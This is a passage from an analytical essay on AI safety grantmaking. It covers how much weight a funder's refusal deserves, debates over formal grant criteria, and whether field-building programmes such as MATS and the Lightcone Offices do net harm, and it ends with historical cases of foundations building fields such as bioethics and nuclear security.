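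These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the effect among AI safety funders, but one funder has described something like it. In the 2022 update on Open Philanthropy's field-building grants, Claire Zabel wrote that "emotional pain tolerance and reputational concerns" had sometimes held her back, for example from arguing for very uncertain grants with little evidence behind them and a reasonable chance of going badly. She considered this a weaker pattern than her slowness to adapt when circumstances changed. She was describing uncertain grants in general, but a second attempt at something that has already disappointed fits that description.

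Boards can add to the pressure. In Buteau and Glickman's survey, 34% of foundation chief executives felt pressure from their board to withhold information about failures, and 37% hesitated to share it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *One Third of Foundation CEOs Are Reluctant to Disclose Failures, Report Says* (2018). Only a quarter of the invited executives responded, and those with the most to hide may have been the least likely to reply.

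Later funders make worse judgements when foundations keep the reasons for past failures secret. Only 6% of the foundation executives knew quite a bit about what wasn't working at other foundations with similar goals. If a funder knows that a programme closed but not why, it can't tell whether to blame the idea, the team or the timing, so it doubts a new team because of problems that may have been specific to the old one.

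The big AI safety funders differ from these foundations in some ways. The median foundation in the survey gave about $16 million a year, roughly 4% of what Coefficient gave to AI safety alone in 2025. Several AI safety funders also answer mainly to one or two living donors, who may be more or less tolerant of failure than a cautious board. Open Philanthropy has been fairly open about its mistakes, as Zabel's update shows, but Arkose still got little explanation of why funders had turned it down.

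New staff can be less afraid of blame because they don't have to defend their predecessors' decisions. Hewlett had a new president, group head and programme officer by the time it ended its initiative. Hudson Institute's *Hewlett Foundation Should Be More Open About Shuttered Program* objects that the main evidence for the decision was the 2010 survey, which Hewlett had possessed for years. As late as 2012, Brest had reportedly called one grantee's work the most important in the nonprofit sector. Hewlett replied that the new team had taken a fresh look with several more years of experience and a completed evaluation. New staff could just as well revive an idea their predecessors had given up on, but they would then be responsible for it themselves.

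Finally, it takes time to find out why something failed. In the foundation survey, half of the executives said a lack of capacity, such as staff time or expertise, made it harder to learn what worked. Zabel noticed that grantmakers can spend the most time on applications close to the funding bar, even though those decisions matter least, because such a grant is worth about as much as whatever else the money would buy. She thought further investigation rarely showed such a grant to be really promising or harmful.

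A quick refusal can therefore be a sensible use of a grantmaker's time, even when the project deserved a closer look. In 2025, Coefficient's field-building team gave away about $7,000 per hour of staff time. If the team divided its time in proportion to the money, a request the size of Arkose's would get about 30 hours. That is enough to read the record and interview the founder, but probably not to trace what happened to the people an earlier project had tried to help.

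## Does a refusal show that a project is weak?

In its last public appeal, Arkose told donors that several funders had judged it just below their bar for funding. A donor could read that as a warning from people who had examined it more closely, or as a sign that a decent project had narrowly missed out. The right reading depends on what those funders knew and why they declined.

### What an earlier funder may know

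Proposals that other funders have already declined tend to be worse than average, for reasons the next funder can't see. This is called adverse selection, and it resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize most. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a 2026 advice post for new grantmakers, applies the idea to giving. If other funders would pay for a good project, a donor's money makes a difference only when they have all declined it. Some of them may have known something the donor doesn't, so the donor should expect less of the project than the application suggests.

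Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, gives anonymised cases, mostly from work for the Long-Term Future Fund. One academic wanted money for what the application called new research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Linch that this line of research was common. Another applicant had produced no results from an earlier research grant and never explained why. Linch looked into rumours about one applicant and concluded that the person's integrity was too doubtful. Linch lists plagiarism, faked data and broken contracts as examples of problems that can lead to this conclusion. A later funder would be unlikely to learn any of this from the application. Other grantmakers or private donors later funded many of the projects.

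Linch picked these cases partly because they were interesting or risky, so they don't show how often a refusal rests on hidden information. The fund usually declined a project because the expected results didn't justify the cost. Perhaps the most common reason among the examples was that an earlier grant had produced mediocre work, and a later donor can often check that work. In one case, Linch was looking into some minor worries about an applicant when another grantmaker funded the project, apparently without making the same checks, and none of the worries came true.

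The need for screening also depends on how bad the worst projects are. In the comments, someone from Manifund imagined 100 projects, of which one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing. Funding them all gains 600, so missing the best project loses more value than backing the bad ones. If instead two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, funding them all loses 1,000, and careful screening becomes essential. The commenter thought the first case was more realistic and doubted that Manifund should spend much on avoiding adverse selection.

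The simplest precaution is to ask the funders who said no. According to Linch, other funders often don't think to ask, and applicants don't always mention an earlier refusal.

### When funders copy one another

A funder defers to another when it treats the other's decision as evidence instead of investigating the project itself. This saves time, and a donor with $5,000 to give can't spend a week on each proposal. But if several funders defer to the same refusal, one funder's judgment can look like several independent ones.

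Suppose half of all proposals are good, and a funder who investigates declines 30% of the good ones and 80% of the weak ones. After one refusal, the chance that a project is good falls from 50% to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.40), or 27%. If a second funder investigates independently and also declines, the chance falls to 12%. If the second funder only copied the first, the chance stays at 27%, and anyone who counts the second refusal as separate evidence will be too pessimistic. If the first funder declined for lack of time and everyone else copied that decision, the chance is still 50%, no matter how many funders decline.

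AI Safety Support's donor took a delay at the Long-Term Future Fund as a sign of doubt, when in fact the fund was short of money. Austin Chen similarly held back from AI Safety Camp partly because he couldn't tell why other donors weren't keener. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders told the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress, "I was mainly deferring to what DC people told me." That may have been reasonable for someone who didn't know Washington, but the recommender wasn't judging the group independently.

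Donors can also be wrong about which projects a fund would approve. Several told one of Linch's colleagues that they had funded a project because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would fund it, and they could do so faster. In several cases, the fund had already rejected the project.

### Refusals without an investigation

If a funder has too few staff, many of its refusals say little about the projects. Take the same invented numbers, but suppose the funder investigates only some proposals, chosen at random, and declines the rest unread. A later funder who knows only that the answer was no should then estimate:

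| Share of proposals the first funder investigates | Chance that a refused project is good |
|---|---|
| All | 27% |
| Half | 42% |
| One in five | 47% |
| None | 50% |

Funders glance at proposals and reject the ones that look least promising, so even a hasty refusal is some evidence that a project is weak, though less than a refusal that follows an investigation.

Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, writes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that Coefficient regularly turned down proposals that were plausibly above its funding bar, or left them waiting too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them. Hazell's rough, 20-minute estimate was that 30 to 60 people worldwide were doing AI safety grantmaking. Hazell wanted more people to become grantmakers, but was leaving Coefficient for another funder and had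 little reason to exaggerate how many good projects it missed.

In about 2023, before the current boom, Asya, commenting as abergal, advised against drawing strong conclusions about a project's cost-effectiveness merely because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it. Only one person at Open Philanthropy worked full-time on technical AI safety grants. Asya, who also chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, estimated that about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. So if Open Philanthropy hadn't funded one of the fund's better applicants, that applicant had usually not applied there.

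A shortage of money has a similar effect. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored proposals from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold. They later raised this threshold from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9, so a proposal that scored 2.7 would have been funded before the change and refused after it. Lightspeed Grants, a funding round in 2023, received about 600 requests. One evaluator found $15–20 million of grants that met their usual standard but expected Lightspeed to give out only $5–10 million. On those figures, Lightspeed would turn down between a third and three-quarters of those grants by dollar value.

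### Why does a good grantee still need money?

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. He said that when Coefficient hired one fewer, the money usually sat in an account for another year. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), found this hard to reconcile with SFF's methods. SFF's temporary recommenders move millions of dollars on the common-sense judgement that an organisation seems good and short of money. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop. He named five organisations, including MATS and Apollo, that could each use another $10 million well.

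Muehlhauser replied that an organisation can have a funding gap even when Coefficient thinks it is doing well:

- It wants money from other funders, which is scarcer than Coefficient's.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear Coefficient's bar.
- It has only recently found a use for more money, and Coefficient can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting in Coefficient's queue, and nobody will be free to look at it soon.

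Only a refusal based on the funding bar involves a judgement of what the extra money would achieve. An organisation refused for that reason may still be good, and a donor with a lower bar could reasonably fund it. The other three reasons should hardly lower anyone's opinion of the project.

Muehlhauser guessed that many of SFF's latest grantees were in one of these positions, and Coefficient was happy to fund many of them generously itself. But he knew things about some of the others that made him more pessimistic, and he wondered whether recommenders with more time and context would have chosen them. This is adverse selection again, and SFF's recommenders can't allow for it unless someone tells them about it. A commenter, Larks, suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which of the reasons applied to each applicant. In reply to Alexander's main point, Muehlhauser said the new staff would spend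 most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, whereas SFF, as far as he knew, almost entirely responds to applications.

Several readers doubted that the shortage was as bad as Muehlhauser said. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that there was one grantmaker for every 28 people in the field, which seemed plenty, since many grants are renewals. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that it was better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work in the field if they had funding. Aaron Scher thought Coefficient had plenty of money but not enough obviously strong applicants, in which case hiring more grantmakers might not help.

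If Scher is right, most refused proposals are probably weak, because funders with money to spare would have funded the strong ones. If funders are short of staff instead, more of the refused proposals are good. Hazell's experience supports this second view for AI governance, though the balance may differ elsewhere and may be changing. In June 2026, Hazell's impression was that AI safety funders were investigating grants less rigorously than a year before. That should mean they refuse fewer proposals for lack of time, but they will base each decision on less evidence.

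A funder can also be wrong about a whole area. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving said it had been slow to act on its view that advances in AI made technical safety work more valuable, and was "playing catch-up". It had sometimes wished that other funders had made different bets, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been funding some technical work independently. If ten technical projects failed to get money from Open Philanthropy before then, the reason might be a single mistaken priority rather than weaknesses in the projects. Good Ventures has also excluded some subjects, such as the moral status of AI systems, and later become willing to consider them again.

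### Should funders use formal criteria?

The Center for AI Policy shut down in 2025 after failing to raise enough money from the main AI safety funders. In a seven-part critique, its director mostly argues that these funders pay for too much policy research and too little political advocacy, but the last part attacks how they choose grants. The Center did direct work rather than field-building, but it sought money from the same funders as Arkose and got similarly thin explanations for being refused.

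The director had spent five years running competitions for homelessness funding, in which judges scored each application against published criteria. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Everyone could see the scores afterwards. By contrast, Open Philanthropy mentioned the Center's counterfactual impact and doubts about the Center's political aptitude in its final email, but gave no scores or benchmarks. Longview wrote that the Center was doing good work but that other opportunities were more promising, and the Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection.

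The critique argues that funders who don't write down their criteria can't tell whether they are choosing the best projects or the most familiar ones. It proposes scoring each application on weighted factors and letting grantmakers overrule the total if they explain why. The director estimates that half a percent of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants would provide at least $600,000 a year for this, enough for a couple of full-time staff.

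He sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders a week before publication. They corrected some factual errors, but he thought none of these affected his main point. In the published version, he credits Open Philanthropy with listing six considerations, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but objects that it weighs them "holistically". After publication, he retreated from his claim that outcomes in AI policy were too distant and uncertain for funders to learn much from experience, saying he only meant that assessing such grants takes more deliberate effort than usual.

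Grantmakers gave several reasons for working informally. One worried that applicants would chase the targets, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. The director answered that the criteria could score the quality of meetings too. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund wrongly doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria; the critique links to scoring guides from several foundations. The manager also said the fund deliberately used people with different principles, which a single scoring guide would make harder. Habryka said that few competent candidates want to be full-time grantmakers, and that assessing a part-timer's judgement takes as long as assessing a full-timer's, even though the part-timer will do a quarter of the work. The director suggested hiring full-time staff from ordinary foundations and leaving technical questions to part-time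 advisers.

The critique shows that funders didn't explain their refusals well, but it doesn't show that the refusals were wrong. Its author also had an obvious interest in the answer. Field-building is harder to score than housing, because a guide that gave points for placements would reward programmes for admitting people who were already on their way into the field.

Scoring every project numerically has its own problems. One fund manager once suggested comparing projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later came to think that such estimates were very hard to get right. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* reports that its author's team relies heavily on numerical estimates, but warns that most people's are "much worse than mere intuition". Written criteria are still useful without a formula. If a grantmaker records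 that a project was rejected because of its cost or a weak team, the applicant and the next funder can check that specific reason.

### How well do funders predict results?

Open Philanthropy has tested its own judgement of grants. Its staff often attach predictions to a proposed grant, such as an 80% chance that they will want to renew it. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that they had made 2,850 by March 2022 and had scored 743 as true or false. The main measure was the Brier score,

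(1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²,

where *pᵢ* is the stated probability and *yᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217. Someone who gave every prediction a 68% chance of being right, and was right 68% of the time, would do about as well.

The stated probabilities were mostly reliable. Events that staff rated 60% likely, for example, happened roughly 60% of the time. The exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence. Only slightly more than half of those came true, but there were just eight of them. Staff were weaker at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't, which is called resolution. Open Philanthropy's resolution score was 0.037 out of a maximum of 0.25. Its overall score is roughly 0.25 minus 0.037, plus about 0.004 for miscalibration.

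These results suggest that a grantmaker's quick guess about a particular project deserves only modest weight, even when the grantmaker knows the project well enough to recommend it. They don't show that Open Philanthropy chose its grants little better than by chance, because staff made most of the predictions in seconds or minutes, and many were about milestones such as hiring, across all the causes it funded. However, staff usually scored their own predictions, which may have made the predictions look more accurate than they were.

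The check also leaves out refusals, because Open Philanthropy logged predictions only after approving a grant. A funder could track refusals with little effort by writing down a prediction for each serious proposal it declines, then looking two years later at those that found money elsewhere. The sample would be biased, because other funders would have picked the more promising projects, but it would show whether the funder kept missing the same kind of project.

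### What a refusal should tell the next funder

A refusal deserves the most weight when the funder investigated the project, had relevant expertise or private information, and had similar goals to the next funder. It deserves little weight when the funder ran out of time or money, did not fund work on the subject, or followed another funder's decision.

Larks's suggestion would provide much of this information with little work for funders. With the applicant's permission, a funder could tell others whether it had investigated the proposal and whether it refused because of scope, its funding bar or a specific concern. Linch gives good reasons for not publishing full explanations: they can expose private information, take time to write, provoke anger and put off promising applicants. Giving only the category of reason avoids most of these problems. But if the category is a specific concern,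 other funders might avoid the applicant without ever learning what the concern was, so the funder should be willing to discuss it privately with anyone considering a grant.

Applicants need slightly more detail about a refusal than other funders do. The Center for AI Policy's director wrote that he would probably have accepted funders' judgement if they had named people the group had offended or explained why its proposals were unrealistic. Arkose never learned whether funders thought its calls changed too little, feared that the calls put researchers off, or simply preferred other grants. The first would have been a reason to measure results better, the second to change the calls, and the third to look for a donor with a lower bar.

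## Do funders fear that field-building does harm?

In March 2023, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, closed the shared offices it ran in Berkeley. Oliver Habryka, who founded the offices, had come to suspect that they were doing harm. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) collects the messages in which he and his colleague Ben Pace gave their reasons to the people who worked there.

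The offices opened in August 2021. About 500 to 600 people used them, counting guests and people who came to parties, and about 100 had more or less permanent access. Lightcone paid $70,000 a month in rent, $35,000 for food and drink, and $5,000 for contractors. Staff time added about $75,000 a year, bringing the total to around $116,000 a month. The rent was about 50% higher than it needed to be, because Lightcone had started in a WeWork to test whether anyone wanted an office, then avoided long leases while it looked for a permanent space.

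Habryka had thought the offices were valuable because they helped a community that was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, but he had doubted this for some time. In October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed, he listed many reasons to worry that much AI safety field-building made the world worse. The collapse strengthened his doubts because he thought the dishonesty at FTX was "not that far from par for the course" in the wider community; the lost money had little to do with it.

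Habryka also thought the community had helped AI companies. Safety researchers had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He guessed that RLHF had made AI much easier to sell and so attracted a lot of investment. He thought Anthropic's plan was to build powerful AI and then be more careful with it than others would be. That required trust in Anthropic's leaders, because if they didn't deserve it, the company was just another competitor in a race. He could judge their character only slightly better than he could judge that of FTX's leaders.

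Habryka wasn't certain of any of this, but he thought harm was likely enough that he couldn't justify the effort and money. He also suspected he was partly rationalising, because he disliked how professional his social circle had become.

Some of Pace's reasons were practical. Pace needed to spend at least a fifth of each week at the offices to run them well, and saw few new collaborations there except between people who already knew each other. Pace also worried about who was benefiting from the offices. Lightcone had invited people partly for their standing in the community, and major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX could count towards that standing. Pace increasingly doubted that these people cared about ethics or had done great work.

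Lightcone later opened Lighthaven, a conference venue that charges for most things and has only 10 to 20 permanent residents. Its staff still believed in bringing people together in person, but no longer wanted to support the community indiscriminately.

A funder who shares Habryka's doubts won't be reassured by evidence that a programme recruits many people. Suppose the funder values the average recruit at −0.1, on a scale where a good safety researcher is worth 1. If a study finds that a programme added 100 people rather than the 20 the funder had assumed, the programme's estimated value falls from −2 to −10.

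Some grantmakers seem to have worried about growth. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that grantmakers had held back the growth of young organisations, sometimes deliberately. The piece also mentions an influential 2022 memo that argued against "mass movement building" because it would lower the quality of the field. Kidd names no grantmakers and runs an organisation that would gain from faster growth. Coefficient Giving evidently doesn't think field-building is harmful overall, since it has a team dedicated to funding it.

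### Did worrying about AI help create the AI companies?

In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader argued that earlier efforts to spread concern about AI had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The reader wasn't sure whether to count those companies when judging field-building, but wrote that if they do count, it has "probably been strongly net negative to date".

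The argument is that anyone who warns about artificial general intelligence (AGI) also spreads the idea that it is possible and enormously powerful. Some of the most capable people who hear the warning decide to build it, perhaps hoping to do so more safely than others would. Their companies then compete, and AI advances faster, leaving less time to make it safe. Habryka made much the same case in a 2022 list. He thought people worried about AGI were responsible for a large share of the progress towards it. He conceded that this might be because the community attracts intelligent people who are open to strange ideas, in which case some of them might have built AI anyway.

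Safety research may also speed up AI, and RLHF is a possible example. In January 2026, Kidd said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that "all safety work is capabilities work", because people want a more powerful AI once they can steer it. Kidd was "50-50" on whether RLHF had sped up AI unnecessarily. Kidd thought that someone else would probably have developed it before long, and that the safety field was then too small to have done much with an extra year or two.

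Habryka himself gave one of the best replies to the argument about the companies. He wrote that anyone who blames field-building for all three must credit it just as broadly, including for people with a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons and for a body of ideas that others now use to work out what to do. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from acceleration, though he still found it "pretty plausible" that field-building had done more harm than good. Another reply was that, without the movement, the world would be facing the same risks with less understanding of them, and AI would not have arrived late enough for society to prepare much better.

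These replies show that helping to start AI companies doesn't by itself mean field-building did more harm than good. But nobody has estimated how many years sooner AI will arrive because of those companies, or how much good the movement did. Those extra years would also have been less useful without people working on safety. A sceptic could answer that the harm and the good came from different activities, and that funders could have paid for books and research on the risks without helping anyone start an AI company.

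A funder deciding on a new grant should count only its future effects, and on that basis the case for field-building is stronger. AI now attracts so much commercial money that a few more recruits can hardly speed it up. According to Kidd, the leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold a year. But the founding of OpenAI suggests that one unusual founder could still outweigh hundreds of ordinary recruits.

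Kidd knew of only two start-ups with roots in AI safety that made training data for AI companies, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. A commenter expected many more such start-ups within a year or two, because selling training data had only recently become very profitable. Counting organisations is also a poor test of whether field-building does harm, because it gives each one equal weight, so DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would add only three to the count.

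### How many alumni work on making AI more capable?

Another reader worried that programmes create "pipelines into AI capabilities work", meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. In the 2024 MATS alumni survey, only one respondent (1.4%) worked on capabilities, while 49% had jobs or internships in alignment.

The capabilities figure changes easily depending on who is counted and how their work is classified. MATS first published it as 7%, then removed people who hadn't finished the programme by the cut-off date. Including two people who replied late would make it 4.1%, or three out of 74. One of those three was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which clearly counts as capabilities work, but another answer mentioned "AI safety-boosting startups", which is less clear.

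In 2026, someone from MATS commented on Asya's post that eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities, a less favorable ratio. The commenter said this came from data that follow alumni over time, but gave no counts. The ratio is compatible with what MATS has published. If 80% of alumni work in safety, it implies that 10% work in capabilities and 10% do something else. It is also more believable than the 35 to 1 from the 2024 survey, because people who had joined a capabilities team had less reason to respond.

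Whether eight to one is good enough depends on how much harm a capabilities researcher does. Let *h* be that harm as a multiple of the good one safety researcher does. If 80 of 100 alumni work in safety and 10 in capabilities, their total value is 80 − 10*h*, which is positive when *h* is below 8. In 2023, MATS thought that one more of its typical scholars working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers, which puts *h* between 0.1 and 0.2. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation, and that safety had more easy problems left to solve. The 2026 commenter now thought 100 was closer, though 10 "isn't crazy".

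However, MATS generally counts people on safety teams at AI companies as working in safety. Habryka thinks such jobs have pressured many researchers to understate the risks. Another commenter worried that making today's models more reliable helps companies sell them without solving the harder problem of controlling much smarter ones. The last column of the table shows what happens if a critic counts some of the 80 safety staff as capabilities staff, using an invented figure of 30.

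| Harm per capabilities researcher (*h*) | Value with 80 in safety and 10 in capabilities | Value with 50 in safety and 40 in capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (the 2026 comment) | 79.9 | 49.6 |
| 0.2 (the high end for MATS in 2023) | 78 | 42 |
| 1 | 70 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 | −270 |

The programme does well either way on MATS's own estimates of *h*. Someone who thinks a capabilities researcher does as much harm as a safety researcher does good would still approve of it. A critic who calls it harmful must assume a much higher *h* or think that most safety work at AI companies also does harm.

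But the ratio only describes where alumni ended up. The programme's effect also depends on where they would have gone without it. If *S₀* and *C₀* are the numbers who would have worked in safety and capabilities anyway, the effect is

(80 − *S₀*) − *h* × (10 − *C₀*).

Suppose that without the programme, 50 would have worked in safety and 20 in capabilities. The effect is then 30 + 10*h*, which is positive however harmful capabilities work is, because the programme moved people out of it. If instead 75 would have worked in safety and only 2 in capabilities, the effect is 5 − 8*h*, and the programme does harm if *h* is above about 0.6, even though the eight-to-one ratio is the same.

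MATS has some reason to think it is closer to the first case. In 2023, it said its typical scholar was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and that most would have gone into AI anyway. It paid much less than an industry internship and asked applicants difficult questions about AI safety, partly to put off people who mainly wanted a career in AI. Still, one alumnus in the 2024 survey would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and thought it "unclear (<70%) if the sign here is positive". A comparison with rejected applicants could estimate *S₀* and *C₀* together, if it covered capabilities jobs as well as safety jobs.

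### Other ways to do harm

In an appendix to the same post, Asya lists harms that wouldn't appear in any employment figures. Field-builders can misrepresent important ideas to a wide audience, put off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or give power to people who go on to damage the field. Asya's best guess is that the good has substantially outweighed the bad, even after counting Sam Bankman-Fried's actions. Asya presents this as a personal judgement and doesn't try to answer the critics in detail.

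A small pilot survey by the AI Safety Field Building Hub provides a little evidence on how often outreach puts people off. It interested about four times as many researchers as it aggravated. That looks worthwhile if the aggravated researchers simply lost interest, but not if they were influential and turned their colleagues against the subject.

Growth might also lower the field's standards. Kidd thinks funders and selective programmes can turn weaker applicants away. Habryka, who spent years assessing applications for the Long-Term Future Fund, replied that people who feel entitled to the field's money become hostile when they don't get it, or learn to say whatever gets them accepted. That makes it harder to recognise good applicants.

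MATS was their main example. Habryka thought its typical participant had got steadily worse over the last few cohorts, and that half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disputed this, pointing out that technical ability had risen and that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. But the rate would also fall if Habryka were right, since a more prestigious programme attracts more people who want the prestige. Kidd agreed that mentors increasingly wanted people who could carry out research, usually in machine learning, and cared less about their knowledge of AI safety strategy. So both may be right about the participants and disagree about which skills matter.

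Choosing whom to admit can also do harm. Habryka regretted giving in to social pressure to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of the Lightcone Offices, and feared that the offices had created a social hierarchy based on things he didn't value.

### Habryka's test

Habryka believes that some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, and that the bad kind undermines what the good kind has achieved. When a reader asked how to tell them apart, he said that, as a rule of thumb, a programme is probably bad if it mostly sends people to places where they will have incentives to build more powerful AI or gain power for themselves. He thinks a programme is probably good if it puts people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening and to be accurate about it.

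The test lets funders judge a programme by more than the number of people it recruits. A writing fellowship would probably pass, and a training course that mainly supplies engineers to AI companies would fail. MATS is harder to classify, because its alumni work at Anthropic and OpenAI but also at independent organisations like METR and Redwood Research. The test seems too strict for policy programmes. A fellowship that places people in government makes them more powerful, yet Kidd argues that only governments are likely to get competing AI companies to slow down together.

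Habryka said this was only his best short version, and expected many organisations to turn out better or worse than their category suggests. He was willing to record predictions about whole categories of programme. He also offered Kidd a bet on how a group of newer safety organisations would turn out, with a small panel of trusted outsiders to judge after five years. A funder could ask Habryka to record his predictions about programmes like MATS, then check a few years later where each programme's alumni were working. Judging whether their work had done any good would be harder, because a panel would have to decide whether safety work at a company like Anthropic does more good than harm, and Habryka and Kidd already disagree about that.

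## What happened when funders built fields around other emerging risks?

Philanthropists have been building fields for decades, so in some cases we can see what their funding achieved and whether funders continued it. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) reviewed this history for Open Philanthropy, which wanted lessons for its work on AI. He favoured fields that had once resembled AI risk research in mid-2016, and fields with good written histories. He read or skimmed more than 50 books, studying bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields much more quickly. For example, he aimed to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement.

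Muehlhauser's main conclusion is that funders have tried most of the obvious ways to build a young field, and that these often work. They include workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres for academic subjects, and student clubs, local gatherings and popular media for causes. AI safety funders pay for nearly all of these. But Muehlhauser didn't count how many fellowships or centres had failed, so readers can't use his "often" to estimate the next one's chance of success.

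### Fields that grew and fields that stalled

Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants, and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, raised questions that most doctors didn't want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took up these questions instead, and the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations, among others, paid for institutes where they could work on them full-time. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When courts and government commissions needed experts, they turned to the bioethicists. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did.

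The early funders had spent about $10–20 million on all this by the end of the 1970s. Muehlhauser thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without them, but also that they "got lucky". Part of their luck may have been that American doctors left room for the field they were funding. According to a history he quotes, European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their professional bodies kept their authority over medical ethics, and bioethicists there remained marginal.

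Building the field of geriatrics, the medical care of old people, took a lot more money. The John A. Hartford Foundation dropped most of its other work in the early 1980s to concentrate on geriatrics, and by 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. It paid for research centres, doctoral students and training for doctors, nurses and social workers. It also worked with grantees to get geriatrics questions into medical licensing exams, which gave every medical school a reason to teach the subject. Some grants disappointed, and Muehlhauser found it hard to say how efficiently Hartford had spent the money. But he had little doubt that the foundation sped up the field's growth.

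The conservative legal movement in the United States is the closest match to AI safety funders' situation, because its donors funded an effort that failed and then funded new ones. In the 1970s, they set up law firms to argue conservative cases in the public interest. The firms were organised by region, relied on local businessmen who dropped their principles when profits were at stake, and mostly reacted to what liberals did. In 1980, Michael Horowitz bluntly described these problems in a report for the Scaife Foundation and told donors to organise by issue, move to Washington, depend less on business and compete for students at universities. Over the next decade or so, the foundations shifted money from the activities he had criticised to new organisations, including the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers, and a second set of law firms.

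The second set of firms brought, and sometimes won, important cases before the Supreme Court, which the first had hardly managed despite millions of dollars in donations. The Court also became more conservative in those years, which would have helped any conservative firm. Still, it was useful that the donors blamed the design and the organisations but kept the aim, and that they got a written diagnosis specific enough to act on. Steven Teles, the political scientist whose history Muehlhauser relies on, notes that the change came from new organisations, and that the old ones adapted much later if at all.

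Teles also thinks these donors did well because they didn't insist on measurement. They knew the people they funded, trusted their own judgement of them and accepted vague goals that might take decades. The movement did produce some measurable results. Henry Manne, who promoted the economic analysis of law, had taught 40% of federal judges in his seminars by 1990, and 16 of the 33 economists he helped through law school got academic jobs. But Teles studied a movement that succeeded, and historians are less likely to write about donors who spent decades trusting the wrong people.

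Muehlhauser looked at two fields that barely grew. Cryonics means freezing people who have just died, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposal to build machines that assemble objects atom by atom. Supporters of both sought popular attention before doing much technical work, and were dismissive of cryobiologists and chemists, the scientists in the closest fields. Those scientists then shut them out. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists from joining and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had founded the field, and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

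Muehlhauser is very unsure that these tactics mattered. Both fields rest on claims that many scientists find implausible, which alone could explain their slow growth. If the tactics did matter, offending machine-learning researchers could slow the growth of AI safety too, as some funders may have feared when they considered Arkose.

Sometimes the funders had little to do with a field's growth. The share of Americans who named pollution among the problems most in need of government attention rose from 17% to 53% between 1965 and 1970. Foundations gave seed money to most of the new environmental organisations, but they were involved in very few of the roughly 12,000 local events on the first Earth Day, in 1970. A foundation that had started funding environmental groups in 1965 would have had impressive results to report five years later, whether or not its grants had contributed to them.

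### Three programmes against catastrophe

Funders of work on catastrophic risks face a further difficulty, because success means that no catastrophe happens. Three American foundations have published accounts of how their large programmes of this kind ended.

| Funder and field | Period of grants | Total | Average per year | How the funder judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur, nuclear security | Late 2014 to mid-2020 | $100.8M | $18M | Progress towards a stable system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and a deal on weapons material by 2030 |
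| Hewlett, cybersecurity policy | 2014 to 2023 | $157M | $16M | Whether a capable field of experts existed and could last |
| Sloan, biosecurity | 2000 to 2010 | $44.1M | $4M | In retrospect, growth in government attention and funding |

### Nuclear security: a goal out of reach

The MacArthur Foundation spent $460 million on nuclear security over three decades, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. In 2015, it made the subject one of its "Big Bets", time-limited programmes meant to transform a problem. Countries had cut their nuclear weapons from 70,000 at the height of the Cold War to nearly 16,000, but they still held enough highly enriched uranium and plutonium for tens of thousands more. MacArthur wanted countries to stop producing this material and get rid of their existing stocks.

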